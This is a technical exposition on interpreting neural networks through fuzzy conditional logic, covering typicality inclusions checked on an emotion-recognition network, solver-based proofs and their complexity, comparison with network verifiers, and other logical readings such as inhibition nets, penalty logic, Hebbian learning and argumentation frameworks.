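P(D | T(C)) = (sum of D(x) over the typical Cs) / (number of typical Cs)

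This measure is the average degree of D among the typical Cs. For raised lip corners in typical happy faces, Bartoli and colleagues report a value above 4/5, even though the inclusion has 35 counterexamples at that level. With this average, one face can change the result by at most 1/255, or about 0.004.

The counts in the table also limit the average for the two statements with degree 0. It must be between 0.69 and 0.81 for cheeks and lip corners in happy faces, and between 0.57 and 0.67 for brows or eyelids in surprised faces. These ranges don't overlap, so the probabilities distinguish two statements that receive the same verdict.

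A probability of 0.8 for raised lip corners could mean that every face has them to degree 0.8, or that four fifths of the faces have them fully and the rest not at all, so it is not necessarily the share of faces that have them. Readers still need the counterexamples to tell whether a minority of faces behaves differently, so Alviano and colleagues describe the probabilities as complementary information.

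The probabilities also depend on which images are in the test set. In *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models* (2022), Bartoli, Botta and colleagues assumed that every image in Δ was equally probable. But they had removed some photographs and added altered copies of others to balance the classes. The test set is almost exactly a fifth of the processed collection, so it probably includes some of these copies. If it does, a single unusual photograph can count several times in the average and in the number of counterexamples.

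### How the choice of stimuli can reverse a statement

Suppose someone tests the happy unit from the four-face example on only two faces, c (a smile and a frown at once) and d (a plain frown). The typical happy face is now c, which frowns fully, so "typical happy faces frown" is true to degree 1.

This verdict is correct about c and d but misleading about the unit, whose weight for frown is −3. The verdict arose only because both faces in the domain frown, so no test on them could separate frowning from happiness. When the domain also contains a and b, the plain smile becomes the typical happy face, and the degree of the same statement drops to 0.

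The most typical happy face in this case has an activation of only 0.5, which is a warning sign. Reporting the highest degree alongside each verdict would reveal domains that contain no clear example of a concept. The typical happy faces in the emotion experiment pass this test, with outputs above 0.9. However, high outputs do not show whether the network relies on a movement or the movement merely accompanies smiling in the photographs.

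The results of a check therefore apply to faces in general only to the extent that the test images represent them. If the 255 typical happy faces were a random sample, finding no exception among them would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with exceptions among just over 1% of such faces. Alviano and colleagues argue that exceptions outside the data can be acceptable if the data set is a good sample of the real world and the cost of an exception is tolerable. Someone has to judge both conditions for each application, since neither is a matter of logic. For example, RAF-DB photographs with one clear label may be a poor sample of the faces that a camera in a car would record.

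### What the strongest activations leave out

A typicality inclusion describes the stimuli that activate a unit most strongly. Researchers have long used such stimuli to work out what a hidden unit responds to, and have found that this can be misleading.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, showed that a unit in a widely used language model, or a weighted combination of units, could appear to encode one simple concept when it in fact encoded something far more complex. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's internal representations and partly to the data, because common collections of text cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. In another collection, the sentences that activate the same unit most strongly can suggest an entirely different concept, which is the problem of faces c and d on a realistic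 scale.

Recent studies show a related problem within a single data set. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features of a text classifier, which are directions in its internal activity that a second network has learned to separate. One feature's strongest activations came from passages about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seemed to concern international conflict more broadly. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and to the word "shuttle" in texts unrelated to space. According to the study, features commonly have a clear focus at their strongest activations and a noisier, more mixed meaning at weaker ones.

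The same thing happens with images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated pictures that activated one visual feature to different degrees. The pictures that activated it most strongly clearly showed a tennis ball. At lower levels, the ball was often faint or absent, and the pictures showed green surfaces and lines like those on a tennis court. The statement "Typical cases of this feature contain a tennis ball" would be true but would leave out much of what the feature responds to.

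A unit can also respond to something by becoming less active, as the happy unit does in response to a frown. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a computer model of each neuron it studied in the visual cortex of monkeys to screen 1.2 million photographs. Many of these neurons are systematically suppressed by particular features, so the study reports the photographs that should activate each neuron least as well as those that should activate it most.

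A higher activation also doesn't guarantee a clearer example. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model of brain responses to generate images that would strongly activate an area known to respond to faces. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. According to the paper, such artificial images can also exceed anything found in nature, so it is risky to infer from them what a brain area encodes. A test set of real photographs avoids this second problem.

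Despite these findings, many descriptions of units are still written by starting from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its method with two established ones that both generate descriptions from strongly activating texts. Newer methods add other evidence. For example, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shows a model images that activate a feature strongly, images that activate it weakly, and reconstructions made after turning the feature up or down. It then asks the model for a description that fits all of them.

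As with the label "building" for a hidden unit, such evidence supports only a typicality inclusion. T(unit) ⊑ tennis ball remains true even if the unit also responds to tennis courts. The illusion arises only when a reader drops the T and assumes that everything the unit responds to is a tennis ball. This risk is lower for output units than for hidden ones, because training ties each output unit to a label.

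To test more than the top of the range, Alviano and colleagues suggest adding modifiers such as "slightly" to the logic. One could then ask whether slightly happy faces have raised cheeks or raised lip corners to a degree of at least 2/5. This would test the middle range, where the features for nuclear weapons and tennis balls changed their meaning.

The existing language can already express statements about the lowest activations. If "not happy" has the degree 1 − happy, then T(¬happy) picks out the stimuli that activate the happy unit least. In the four-face example this is the plain frown, so "typical non-happy faces frown" is true to degree 1. The published table of results for the emotion network contains no statement of this form, although checking one would take no more work than checking the others.

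## Proving statements for every possible input

Testing a network on photographs covers only those photographs. To prove the statement "typical happy faces have raised lip corners" for every possible input, one has to derive it from the network's weights. The statement follows from the network's knowledge base if it holds in every canonical model. For a network without loops, a canonical model contains every possible input together with the activations it causes.

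The typical Cs are then the inputs with the highest degree of C anywhere, so testing T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α takes two searches:

1. Find the highest degree of C that any input produces.
2. Among the inputs that produce this degree, look for one that fails the test for D. If none does, the statement follows.

The group's programs search only inputs whose values lie on the truth scale. The happy unit, with weight +4 on smile, −3 on frown and a bias of −1, has two inputs. On a scale of fifths, each of them takes six values, which makes 36 combinations. These four have the highest activations:

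| smile | frown | Weighted sum | Activation | Degree of happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 2.4 | 0.917 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.9002 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 1.8 | 0.858 | 4/5 |

The first three are the typical happy faces. One of them smiles only to degree 4/5, so "typical happy faces smile" follows to degree 4/5. With exact activations, the statement followed to degree 1 because only the face with a full smile and no frown was typical.

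### Leaving the search to a solver

*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* turns the search for typical cases into an answer set program, whose solutions are sets of facts called answer sets. For the happy unit, its rules work as follows:

- A choice rule gives each concept one degree from the scale. Three concepts with six degrees each allow 216 combinations.
- A constraint discards every combination in which the degree of happy differs from the rounded activation. One combination remains for each of the 36 inputs.
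- A preference ranks the remaining answer sets by their degree of happy, and the three faces with degree 1 come out on top.

The statement follows if D passes the test in every preferred answer set. Strict inclusions and facts about individuals become further constraints. Giordano and Theseider Dupré proved that the method always gives the right answer for the rounded degrees. The method can consider one individual at a time because the language for networks cannot express relations between individuals.

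The solver works with whole numbers, so the program scales up the degrees and weights and computes in advance the sums at which the rounded activation changes. With degrees from 0 to 5, the happy unit's sum becomes 4 × smile − 3 × frown − 5, and every sum of 11 or more gives the top degree. For the robot networks, which have a few hundred possible inputs, the queries about the learned rule took less than ten seconds.

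### What the finite scale guarantees

The undecidability proofs that led Giordano and Theseider Dupré to use a finite scale concern fuzzy description logics with general inclusions, meaning strict inclusions between arbitrary compound concepts. Those logics can also describe relations between individuals, which a network's knowledge base does not need. A logic can have infinitely many degrees of truth and still be decidable. In a 1987 paper cited by *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026), Daniele Mundici showed that satisfiability in Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic is NP-complete, and therefore decidable. The undecidability proofs alone therefore do not make a finite scale necessary for networks, though it is a practical choice.

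With a finite scale, the solver works on a slightly different network, which rounds the activation of every unit before passing it on. For example, face b has half a smile and no frown. The real unit gives it an activation of 0.731, which rounds to 4/5. In the solver's network, the half smile is rounded to 2/5, which lowers the sum from 1 to 0.6 and the activation to 0.646, which rounds to 3/5. A check on data would therefore record face b as happy to degree 4/5, but no input in the solver's network has smile 2/5, frown 0 and happy 4/5.

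In deeper networks these errors can add up. If activations are rounded to the nearest fifth, each can be off by up to 0.1. If a unit has 25 incoming connections with weights of 1 or −1, its sum can be off by up to 2.5, enough to raise its activation from 0.5 to 0.92.

Alviano and colleagues prove that such errors vanish in the limit, assuming that the activation function and the operations for "and", "or" and "not" are continuous. If an exact assignment of degrees satisfies φ-coherence, the gap between a concept's rounded degree and the degree computed from its rounded properties shrinks to 0 as the number of steps n grows. If the exact assignment violates φ-coherence for some concept, that concept's gap eventually stays above a fixed amount.

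The verdicts for n = 5 may still be wrong for the real network. Alviano and colleagues point out that a true state of the network may never satisfy the rounded condition exactly, however fine the scale, and that a false one may satisfy it for some values of n. In addition, their theorem concerns the coherence condition and gives no value of n at which the verdicts on typicality inclusions become reliable.

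A finer scale can make the result worse. "Typical happy faces smile" has degree 4/5 for n = 5, degree 1 for n = 10 and degree 8/11 for n = 11. At n = 11, the plain smile's activation of 0.953 is just below the cut-off for degree 1, so the top degree becomes 10/11. That degree covers every activation above 0.864, including the 0.871 of a face that smiles to degree 8/11. From n = 100 on, the statement's degree stays above 0.9, but the experiments used n = 5.

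### How hard the problem is

A counterexample to a typicality inclusion has to be typical, so checking one requires another search through all the inputs to confirm that none has a higher degree of C. Problems with one search inside another like this belong to a complexity class called Π₂ᵖ, and *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* established this class as an upper bound for the problem.

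In 2023, Alviano and colleagues found that the problem is probably easier, because the scale has only a few steps. For each degree above 0, a program can ask two questions:

- Does any input reach this degree of C?
- Does any input with this degree of C fail the test for D?

On a scale of fifths, that makes ten questions. The program finds the highest degree with a "yes" to the first question, and the answer to the second question for that degree decides the result. Each question is an NP problem, which means that a computer can quickly check whether a given input proves a "yes", but finding such an input may take very long. No question depends on the answer to another, so the program can ask them all at once. This puts the problem in the class P^NP[log], which contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve by asking a number of NP questions that grows only with the logarithm of the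 problem's size.

Alviano and colleagues also proved that the problem is complete for this class, so no other problem in the class is harder. Their proof starts from the task of deciding, for a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, whether the largest number of conditions that can be true together is even. They build a knowledge base in which the degree of a concept Sat is the share of conditions that are true, and a concept Even is true when the number of true conditions is even. The typical Sats are the assignments that make the most conditions true, so T(Sat) ⊑ Even follows exactly when that largest number is even.

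The construction uses units connected to themselves to force each variable to be 0 or 1. A steep unit with a single free input has the same effect, so proving statements about networks without loops is no easier in the worst case. Real networks may still be easier than the worst case, so timing tests are necessary.

The first program had trouble with 20 binary inputs and 150 conditionals, mainly because it wrote out its rules for a huge number of possible sums before searching. The 2023 programs only check which interval a sum falls into. The faster of two versions also represents each degree as a series of yes-or-no facts, such as "at least 1/5" and "at least 2/5".

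Alviano and colleagues tested these programs on artificial networks with random weights, ten of each size. They asked whether inputs with the highest output always have at least one of the first two input values at 0.5 or more, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. The faster version gave these results, where the average times cover only the runs that finished:

| Inputs | Units | Conditionals | Solved with 5 degrees | Average time | Solved with 10 degrees | Average time |
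|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 580 | 90% | 139 s | 40% | 393 s |
| 20 | 100 | 2,360 | 60% | 30 s | 50% | 24 s |
| 40 | 200 | 9,520 | 70% | 79 s | 50% | 242 s |
| 80 | 400 | 38,240 | 60% | 309 s | 50% | 412 s |

The number of possible inputs ranges from about 10⁷ in the first row to 10⁸⁰ in the last, but the share of solved queries hardly falls after the second row. For the largest networks with five degrees, every run that finished took between 298 and 339 seconds, while the other 40% were still running after 1,800 seconds. This suggests that a query is either easy once the solver has read in the network, or very hard. A query can be easy because the solver finds a counterexample early. The published figures do not separate refuted statements from proved ones, so they are weak evidence of how often the solver could prove a true statement about a large network.

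A journal version of this work from 2024 adds programs for knowledge bases with loops.

### The happiness-only experiment

For a realistic test, Alviano and colleagues used the network with 2,201 conditionals that separates happy faces from all others. Its data set contained 8,835 images, and the network reached an F1 score of 0.831. Each of its 17 action units can take six values on a scale of fifths, which gives 6¹⁷ possible inputs, or about 17 trillion.

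They examined two statements about what typical happy faces show. The longer one lists a raised inner brow (au1), raised cheeks (au6), raised lip corners (au12) and dimples (au14) as alternatives. The shorter one lists only the cheeks and lip corners. The table compares the solver's verdicts with the results of a check on 2,651 test images, 390 of which were typical happy faces.

| Statement | Minimum degree | Test images | Every input |
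|---|---|---|---|
| T(happiness) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14 | 1/5 | holds | proved in minutes |
| | 2/5 | holds | no answer after hours |
| | 3/5 | holds | no answer after hours |
| | 4/5 | fails | refuted in seconds |
| T(happiness) ⊑ au6 ⊔ au12 | 1/5 | holds | proved |
| | 2/5 | holds | not reported |
| | 3/5 | holds | refuted |
| | 4/5 | fails | refuted |

The shorter statement at 3/5 shows the difference between the two methods. All 390 typical faces in the data have their cheeks or lip corners raised to at least 3/5. But the solver found an input that the rounded network rates just as happy, with neither movement above 2/5.

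The unanswered queries come from the middle of the scale. A counterexample to the longer statement at 1/5 must have all four movements at 0, which leaves about 13 billion inputs to rule out. At 3/5, each movement can be at 0, 1/5 or 2/5, so there are 81 times as many inputs to rule out. At 4/5 there are even more candidates, but some of them are counterexamples, and the solver only has to find one. Queries close to the true limit are therefore the hardest, and their answers would be the most informative.

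The difficulty also depends on how the researchers prepared the data and designed the network. In a variant that used OpenFace's original intensities, which are generally lower than the rescaled ones, the solver found the exact limit for the longer statement, proving it at 1/5 in minutes and refuting it at 2/5 in seconds. A much smaller network, with one hidden layer of eight units, was about as accurate as the main one. Its knowledge base has about 150 conditionals, and the solver checked the same statements in a few seconds, although there were still 6¹⁷ possible inputs. Someone who wants proofs about a classifier would do well to train the smallest network that is accurate enough.

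Checking a statement on data can also save time. The check finds the highest degree at which the statement holds on the images, and Alviano and colleagues propose using this degree as a starting guess for what the solver can prove.

### What a proof adds

A movement can accompany smiling in every photograph without affecting the network. Suppose the happy unit has a third input, teeth, with weight 0, and every face in the data that smiles fully also shows its teeth fully. The statement "Typical happy faces show their teeth" then has degree 1 on the data. But the solver refutes it, because a full smile with a closed mouth has the same activation, so it is just as typical.

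A proved statement about a single input is evidence of what the network uses. If "typical happy faces have raised lip corners" followed to degree 3/5, no input with lip corners raised less than that could reach the top degree for "happy". Lowering the lip corners of a typical happy face below 3/5, with everything else unchanged, would always lower the degree to which the network classifies the face as happy. Checking photographs cannot establish this, because they seldom include the same face with only one muscle changed.

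Rounding is useful here because, with exact activations, even a negligible influence would count. If the weight on teeth were 0.001, a full smile with fully visible teeth would have the highest activation, and "Typical happy faces show their teeth" would then hold to degree 1. With activations rounded to fifths, the same smile with a closed mouth still reaches the top degree, so the statement is false.

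### Inputs that no face could produce

The solver gives equal importance to an ordinary smile and an input that no face could produce. This matters especially for typicality, because typical cases are the inputs with the highest scores, and a search for high scores often leads away from anything in the training data. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that people could not recognise but that image classifiers assigned to familiar categories with more than 99% confidence.

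Unnatural inputs are less of a problem for an emotion network that receives muscle intensities than for one that receives pixels, because each of the 17 numbers is plausible by itself and only the combination can be unnatural. The counterexample to the shorter statement may still be such a combination. In that case, we learn something about the network's formula, but not that the network will make a mistake on any real face.

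Artificial inputs can also distort a result if one of them reaches a higher degree than every real face. No real face is then typical, and a proved statement may be false of the happiest faces in the data. For example, "typical happy faces do not frown" follows for the happy unit, but it is false in the data set that contains only the two frowning faces, c and d. The happiness-only experiment largely avoids this problem because 390 real faces already have the highest possible degree. An artificial input can match that degree but not exceed it, apart from small differences due to rounding inside the network.

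One remedy is to exclude unrealistic inputs by adding axioms, such as the assumption that a happy face has no wrinkled nose, raised upper lip or raised chin. With these three movements (au9, au10 and au17) fixed at 0, the solver proved the longer statement at 3/5 and also the shorter one at 2/5, though this took hours.

These proofs cover only 1 in 216 of the original inputs. The excluded inputs matter if they can occur, and some can. For example, a person can wrinkle their nose while laughing, and the proofs do not apply to that face. Judging whether the assumption is acceptable would take psychologists or data, such as a count of how many of the 390 typical faces satisfy it.

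### Comparison with network verifiers

Tools called verifiers prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given region. Most calculate the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer, instead of trying inputs one by one. For the happy unit, suppose smile is at most 0.5 and frown can be anything. The sum is then at most 4 × 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 1, and the activation is at most 0.731. A plain smile reaches 0.953, so every typical happy face must have a smile value above 0.5. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs and involves no rounding. In deeper networks, the calculated limits are often too wide to prove anything, and the tools then split the region into parts and treat each part separately.

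VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, began in 2020, and its seventh round was scheduled for July 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of test problems. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, while the happiness network has 2,201. All the problems in a set together may take at most six hours, so the time limits are short. One set has networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, roughly the size of the four-emotion network, and allows 100 seconds per problem.

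These figures overstate the verifiers' advantage, because many of the problems cover only a tiny region of possible inputs. A typical problem is to show that slightly changing the pixels of one photograph cannot change its classification. A typicality inclusion covers the whole range of every input, which makes useful limits much harder to calculate. One set of problems in the competition does cover a wide square region, with networks of up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have only two inputs.

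Even so, a verifier could try the queries that the answer set solver left open. For the longer statement at 3/5, it would search for an input with all four movements at 0.5 or less and a happiness output above 0.9. If no such input exists, and at least one input has an output above 0.9, this proves the statement for the real network, with rounding only at the inputs and the output. The competition's format allows such conditions, joined by "and" and "or". Several of the tools also handle ReLU and softmax, which the translation into weighted conditionals does not cover.

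The experiments by Alviano and colleagues did not include a verifier, so it is unclear how one would perform on their queries. Their own solver accepts any weighted knowledge base, even one written by hand, and finds the highest degree of C itself. A verifier would need a separate search to find that degree. The conditional logic's definition of a typical case determines what has to be proved, but any tool that can prove it can be used.

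## Other logical readings of neural networks

In the reading described so far, "typical happy faces smile" is about the inputs that activate the happy unit most. Logicians have connected conditionals with neural networks in other ways since 1991, and under their definitions the same sentence can be false of the same network. The definitions differ in which part of a network counts as a proposition, and in whether a conditional describes a single run of the network or compares many runs.

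### Conditionals between stable states

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, studied networks whose units excite and inhibit one another in loops until the activity stops changing. Their propositions, which they call schemata, are lists of minimum activations, one for each unit. A state satisfies a schema if every unit reaches its minimum. It satisfies two schemata together if every unit reaches the higher of its two minimums, so "and" takes the maximum, while "or" takes the minimum. The fuzzy operations for faces use the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", because their numbers are degrees of truth, not requirements.

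To test "if A, then normally B", one holds every unit at or above the level A requires, lets the network settle, and checks whether the final state also satisfies B. The activity the network adds represents its default assumptions. In one example, unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly. If units 1 and 2 are on, unit 3 comes on, but if unit 4 is on as well, unit 3 stays off. As with Tweety, adding information removes a conclusion.

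The definition works only for networks that always settle. Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg proved that several well-known types do, including Hopfield networks, whose units all influence one another. These types have symmetric connections, meaning the weight between two units is the same in both directions.

Reflexivity and "and" follow directly from the definition. "Or" fails because the "or" of two patterns contains only what they have in common. Suppose units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4 more strongly than unit 2 inhibits it. Units 1 and 2 together activate unit 4, and so do units 2 and 3, but unit 2 alone, which is all the two patterns share, does not.

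Cumulativity is harder to settle. It requires that if A normally leads to B and B normally leads to A, then A and B have the same consequences. Balkenius and Gärdenfors give a network that violates it, with these symmetric connections:

- units 1 and 2, weight 1;
- units 1 and 4, weight 2;
- units 3 and 4, weight 3;
- units 2 and 3, weight −10.

Switching on unit 1 activates units 2 and 4, and unit 2 then blocks unit 3. Switching on unit 4 activates units 1 and 3, and unit 3 then blocks unit 2. Units 1 and 4 therefore activate each other but have different consequences, because whichever of units 2 and 3 comes on first keeps the other off.

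The violation disappears if the effect of an input depends on how active the receiving unit already is, as in many biologically inspired models. In a simulation of the same four units with this change, switching on unit 1 or unit 4 led to the same final state, with unit 2 at 0.12 and unit 3 at 0.71. Every network of this kind that Balkenius and Gärdenfors simulated satisfied cumulativity, but they did not prove that all such networks do.

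### Inhibition nets

In 2001 Hannes Leitgeb proved a result of this kind for inhibition nets, whose units are on or off and whose connections excite or inhibit but have no weights. He also showed that activity spreads through these nets as it does through weighted binary networks without loops. Kisby, Blanco and Moss restate his theorem for the weighted networks in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (2022).

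A proposition is now a set of units. "If A, then normally B" is true when holding the units in A on eventually activates all the units in B. The happy unit illustrates how this differs from typicality. It has a weight of +4 on smile, a weight of −3 on frown and a bias of −1. Suppose it is binary and switches on when its weighted sum, including the bias, exceeds 0. Holding smile on gives a sum of 3, so "if smile, then normally happy" is true. Holding frown on as well lowers the sum to 0, so "if smile and frown, then normally happy" is false.

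The typicality inclusion T(smile) ⊑ happy had a degree of only 0.5 on the four faces, because the face with both a full smile and a full frown counted as a typical smiling face. Leitgeb's definition treats a feature the condition does not mention as absent unless the network activates it, whereas typicality depends on which features occur together in the domain.

The two readings differ even more in the opposite direction, from output to input. "Typical happy faces smile" is true to degree 1, but "if happy, then normally smile" is false under Leitgeb's definition, because activity spreads only forwards, so the happy unit cannot activate an input. His conditionals can therefore describe what a network predicts from given features, but not which features go with a given output.

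The rules that these networks satisfy form a system called CL, which Kraus and colleagues had defined for other reasons. CL keeps the KLM postulates except "or", which it replaces with a rule called loop. Under loop, if A₀ normally leads to A₁, A₁ to A₂, and so on back to A₀, then they all have the same consequences.

Loop holds because there is no feedback. Suppose that A leads to B and B leads to A. First-layer units are active only if they are held on, so A and B must contain the same first-layer units. If the earlier layers agree, any later unit receives the same signals in both cases. If A or B contains that unit, it is on in both final states, because each leads to the other. The two final states are therefore the same in every layer, and the same argument works for longer loops. There can be no race like the one between units 2 and 3 above.

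Leitgeb also proved the converse, called completeness. If a conditional holds in every such network that satisfies a given set of conditionals, then it follows from that set by the rules of CL. Anyone who knows some of a network's conditionals can therefore use CL to infer others without running the network.

### Penalties and symmetric networks

In *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, Pinkas (1991) read the weights of a symmetric network as a set of sentences, each with a penalty. In his penalty logic, a proposition is an ordinary sentence about which units are on. The penalty of a state is the sum of the penalties of the sentences it violates, and the models of the set are the states with the lowest penalty.

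For example, someone might describe faces with three sentences:

- The face smiles or frowns (penalty 3).
- It does not do both (penalty 2).
- It does not frown (penalty 1).

| State | Violated sentences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Smile only | none | 0 |
| Frown only | third | 1 |
| Neither | first | 3 |
| Both | second and third | 3 |

The only model is the plain smile. To find what normally holds of frowning faces, one adds the sentence "the face frowns" with an infinite penalty. The plain frown then has the lowest total penalty, so frowning faces normally do not smile.

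The matching network has two units, smile and frown, with biases of 3 and 2 and a symmetric connection of weight −5. Symmetric networks have an energy, a number that never rises as the units update one at a time. Here, each state's energy is its penalty minus 3, so the network moves towards states with lower penalties. Pinkas showed that penalty logic can describe every symmetric network and that every sentence of the logic translates into one.

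A network can still stop before it reaches a model. If the example network starts with only the frown unit on, the smile unit receives 3 − 5 = −2 and stays off, while the frown unit receives 2 and stays on, so the network is stuck at a penalty of 1. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) points out that such local minima prevent a full equivalence between penalty logic and Hopfield networks. The logic describes the result the network would reach if it always found the lowest energy.

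Penalties rank all the states in a single ordering, as in Lehmann and Magidor's semantics, so rational monotonicity holds. The Italian group's weighted conditionals do not satisfy rational monotonicity, but they also do not require symmetric connections, which a multilayer perceptron lacks.

In *Nonmonotonic inferences and neural networks*, Blutner (2004) connected the two older approaches. He treated network activity as nonmonotonic inference and showed that the knowledge stored in a Hopfield network corresponds exactly to a weighted version of David Poole's system for default reasoning.

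### Conditionals that change with learning

The readings above treat a network's weights as fixed. Kisby and colleagues add a learning operator to Leitgeb's conditionals to express statements of the form "after the network learns A, B holds". They use the simplest form of Hebb's rule, which increases the weight of a connection by a fixed amount whenever the units at both ends are active.

Their example network has five inputs, two hidden units and one output, "flies". A unit switches on when the sum of its inputs reaches 1. The "bird" input activates the first hidden unit, which adds 2 to the sum for "flies", while the second hidden unit subtracts 2. A penguin activates the inputs "bird" and "black and white". At first these activate only the first hidden unit, so "flies" wrongly switches on for penguins.

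The network then learns from an orca, a zebra and a panda. Each activates the black-and-white input and another input that is strong enough to switch on the second hidden unit. Hebb's rule therefore strengthens the connection from "black and white" to that unit each time.

| After learning from | Weight from "black and white" to the second hidden unit | "Birds normally fly" | "Penguins normally fly" |
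|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −2 | true | true |
| the orca | −1 | true | true |
| the zebra | 0 | true | true |
| the panda | 1 | true | false |

After the network is trained on the panda, a penguin activates both hidden units and their effects on *flies* cancel out. This corrects the network's mistake without any training on penguins, but the reason is questionable, because a magpie would activate the same two inputs and so the network no longer implies that magpies fly either.

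The example also contradicts the paper's No Surprises axiom, under which an update never removes a unit from the set that an input activates. Learning from the panda removes the "flies" unit from the set that a penguin activates. The paper's claim that its axioms are sound is therefore false for networks with negative weights, and without negative weights the conditionals would be monotonic.

Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, study a version in which the network repeats the update until further repetition would not change how activity spreads. Once the penguin network has connections of weight 0 from its inputs directly to its output, as their theorem requires, their formula gives 17 as a sufficient number of repetitions. The weight from "black and white" then rises from −2 to 15 after the orca alone, which is enough to change the network's output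 for penguins from flying to not flying.

Repetition makes the effect of learning easier to describe. Schultz Kisby and colleagues proved that any statement about the network after learning can be translated into a statement about the network before learning that mentions only how activity spreads and which units are connected by a path. A complete set of rules for these two notions would therefore also be complete for learning, but it is not known whether the rules they list are complete. They checked the main proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

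With this logic, a user can work out which conditionals a given training example would add or remove, which the typicality inclusions do not show. But the logic covers only binary units and Hebb's rule, while classifiers like the emotion networks have graded activations and normally learn by backpropagation. Kisby and colleagues named backpropagation as a long-term goal in 2022.

### Units as arguments

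Argumentation theory studies how arguments attack and support one another. In the argumentation reading of a network, each unit is an argument and its activation is the argument's strength. A unit supports the units it connects to with positive weights and attacks those it connects to with negative weights. "Typical happy faces frown, −3" becomes "frown attacks happy with strength 3", which is much harder to misread.

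Nico Potyka worked out this correspondence for multilayer perceptrons in 2021, in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*. He uses a unit's bias to set the initial strength of its argument. The happy unit's bias of −1 gives "happy" an initial strength of about 0.27. Half a smile raises the strength to 0.73, and a full frown alone would lower it to 0.02.

Giordano derived a similar semantics from the weighted conditionals. A labelling assigns each argument a degree, and the definition of φ-coherence is unchanged, so the φ-coherent labellings are again the stationary states of the network.

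A labelling explains a single case by showing how much each argument raised or lowered the result. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) adds the typicality operator to obtain general statements. T(happy) → smile then concerns the labellings in which "happy" has its highest degree. The approach also works for other argumentation semantics, including ones unrelated to neural networks.

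Renaming units as arguments does not make a large network readable. The happiness network with 2,201 weighted conditionals would become a graph of 93 arguments with 2,125 attacks and supports. In 2023 Hamed Ayoobi, Nico Potyka and Francesca Toni presented SpArX, a method that groups hidden units in the same layer that have similar activations on the data and merges each group into one unit. It then treats the smaller network as an argument graph.

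If two hidden units always had the same activation and supported "happy" with weights 2 and 1, a single argument with weight 3 could replace them exactly. Real units are only similar, so the smaller graph is an approximation. Ayoobi and colleagues therefore compared its outputs and internal activations with those of the original network. They reported that SpArX gave more faithful explanations than the existing methods they tested. The merged arguments still have no names, so readers have to work out what each one means from its supporters and attackers. Merging could also speed up the solver that derives typicality inclusions from weights, but a proof about the smaller network would not automatically hold for the original.

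### When a network encodes a knowledge base

Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose a general definition of when a network encodes a knowledge base, and show that it fits many existing methods. It has three parts:

- **Mapping.** Each state of the network corresponds to the set of logical interpretations that agree with it. In the most common mapping, each visible unit stands for one atomic sentence, and hidden units stand for nothing.
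- **Aggregation.** The union or the intersection of these sets combines the states in which the network settles, or to which it keeps returning.
- **Encoding.** The network encodes the knowledge base if the combined set is not empty, contains only models of the knowledge base, and is enough to determine everything that follows from it.

Their first example is a network for three rules: C holds if A does, C holds if B does, and A holds. Units A and B each send a signal to a hidden unit h, which sends one to C. All the connections have weight 1, and a unit switches on when its sum is at least 0. Unit A has a bias of +1, which keeps it on, and B has a bias of −1, which keeps it off. Units h and C also have biases of −1, so they switch on only when they receive a signal. Starting with B and C on, the network goes through these states:

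| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network reaches the same final state from any starting state. The mapping ignores h and turns this final state into the interpretation in which A and C are true and B is false. Logic programming treats a sentence as false unless some rule supports it, so this interpretation is also the only model of the three rules, and the network therefore encodes them.

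A classifier requires a different aggregation, because each of its states describes only one stimulus. For the happy unit, an interpretation assigns a degree of happiness to every possible combination of smile and frown. The state for half a smile and no frown agrees with all interpretations that give this combination the degree 0.731. Every other input fixes another degree in the same way. Intersecting these sets of interpretations over all inputs leaves only one, the canonical model used in the proofs. By this definition, the happy unit encodes its three weighted conditionals, and statements such as T(happy) ⊑ smile follow from them.

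If the domain contains only the four faces, the same procedure gives the preferential interpretation. Model checking and entailment therefore use the same mapping and form of aggregation, and differ only in which inputs they include. Taking the union would instead make each state a separate interpretation with a single stimulus, and typicality would again add nothing to strict inclusions.

How meaningful the definition is depends on the mapping. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that with an arbitrary mapping, a network with one stable state could encode any knowledge base, because one could declare that the state stands for all of the knowledge base's models. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about treating physical systems as computers. Requiring one unit for each concept rules this out but does not ensure that the units have the right names. If someone swapped the names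 smile and frown, the happy unit would encode "typical happy faces frown, +4" just as correctly.

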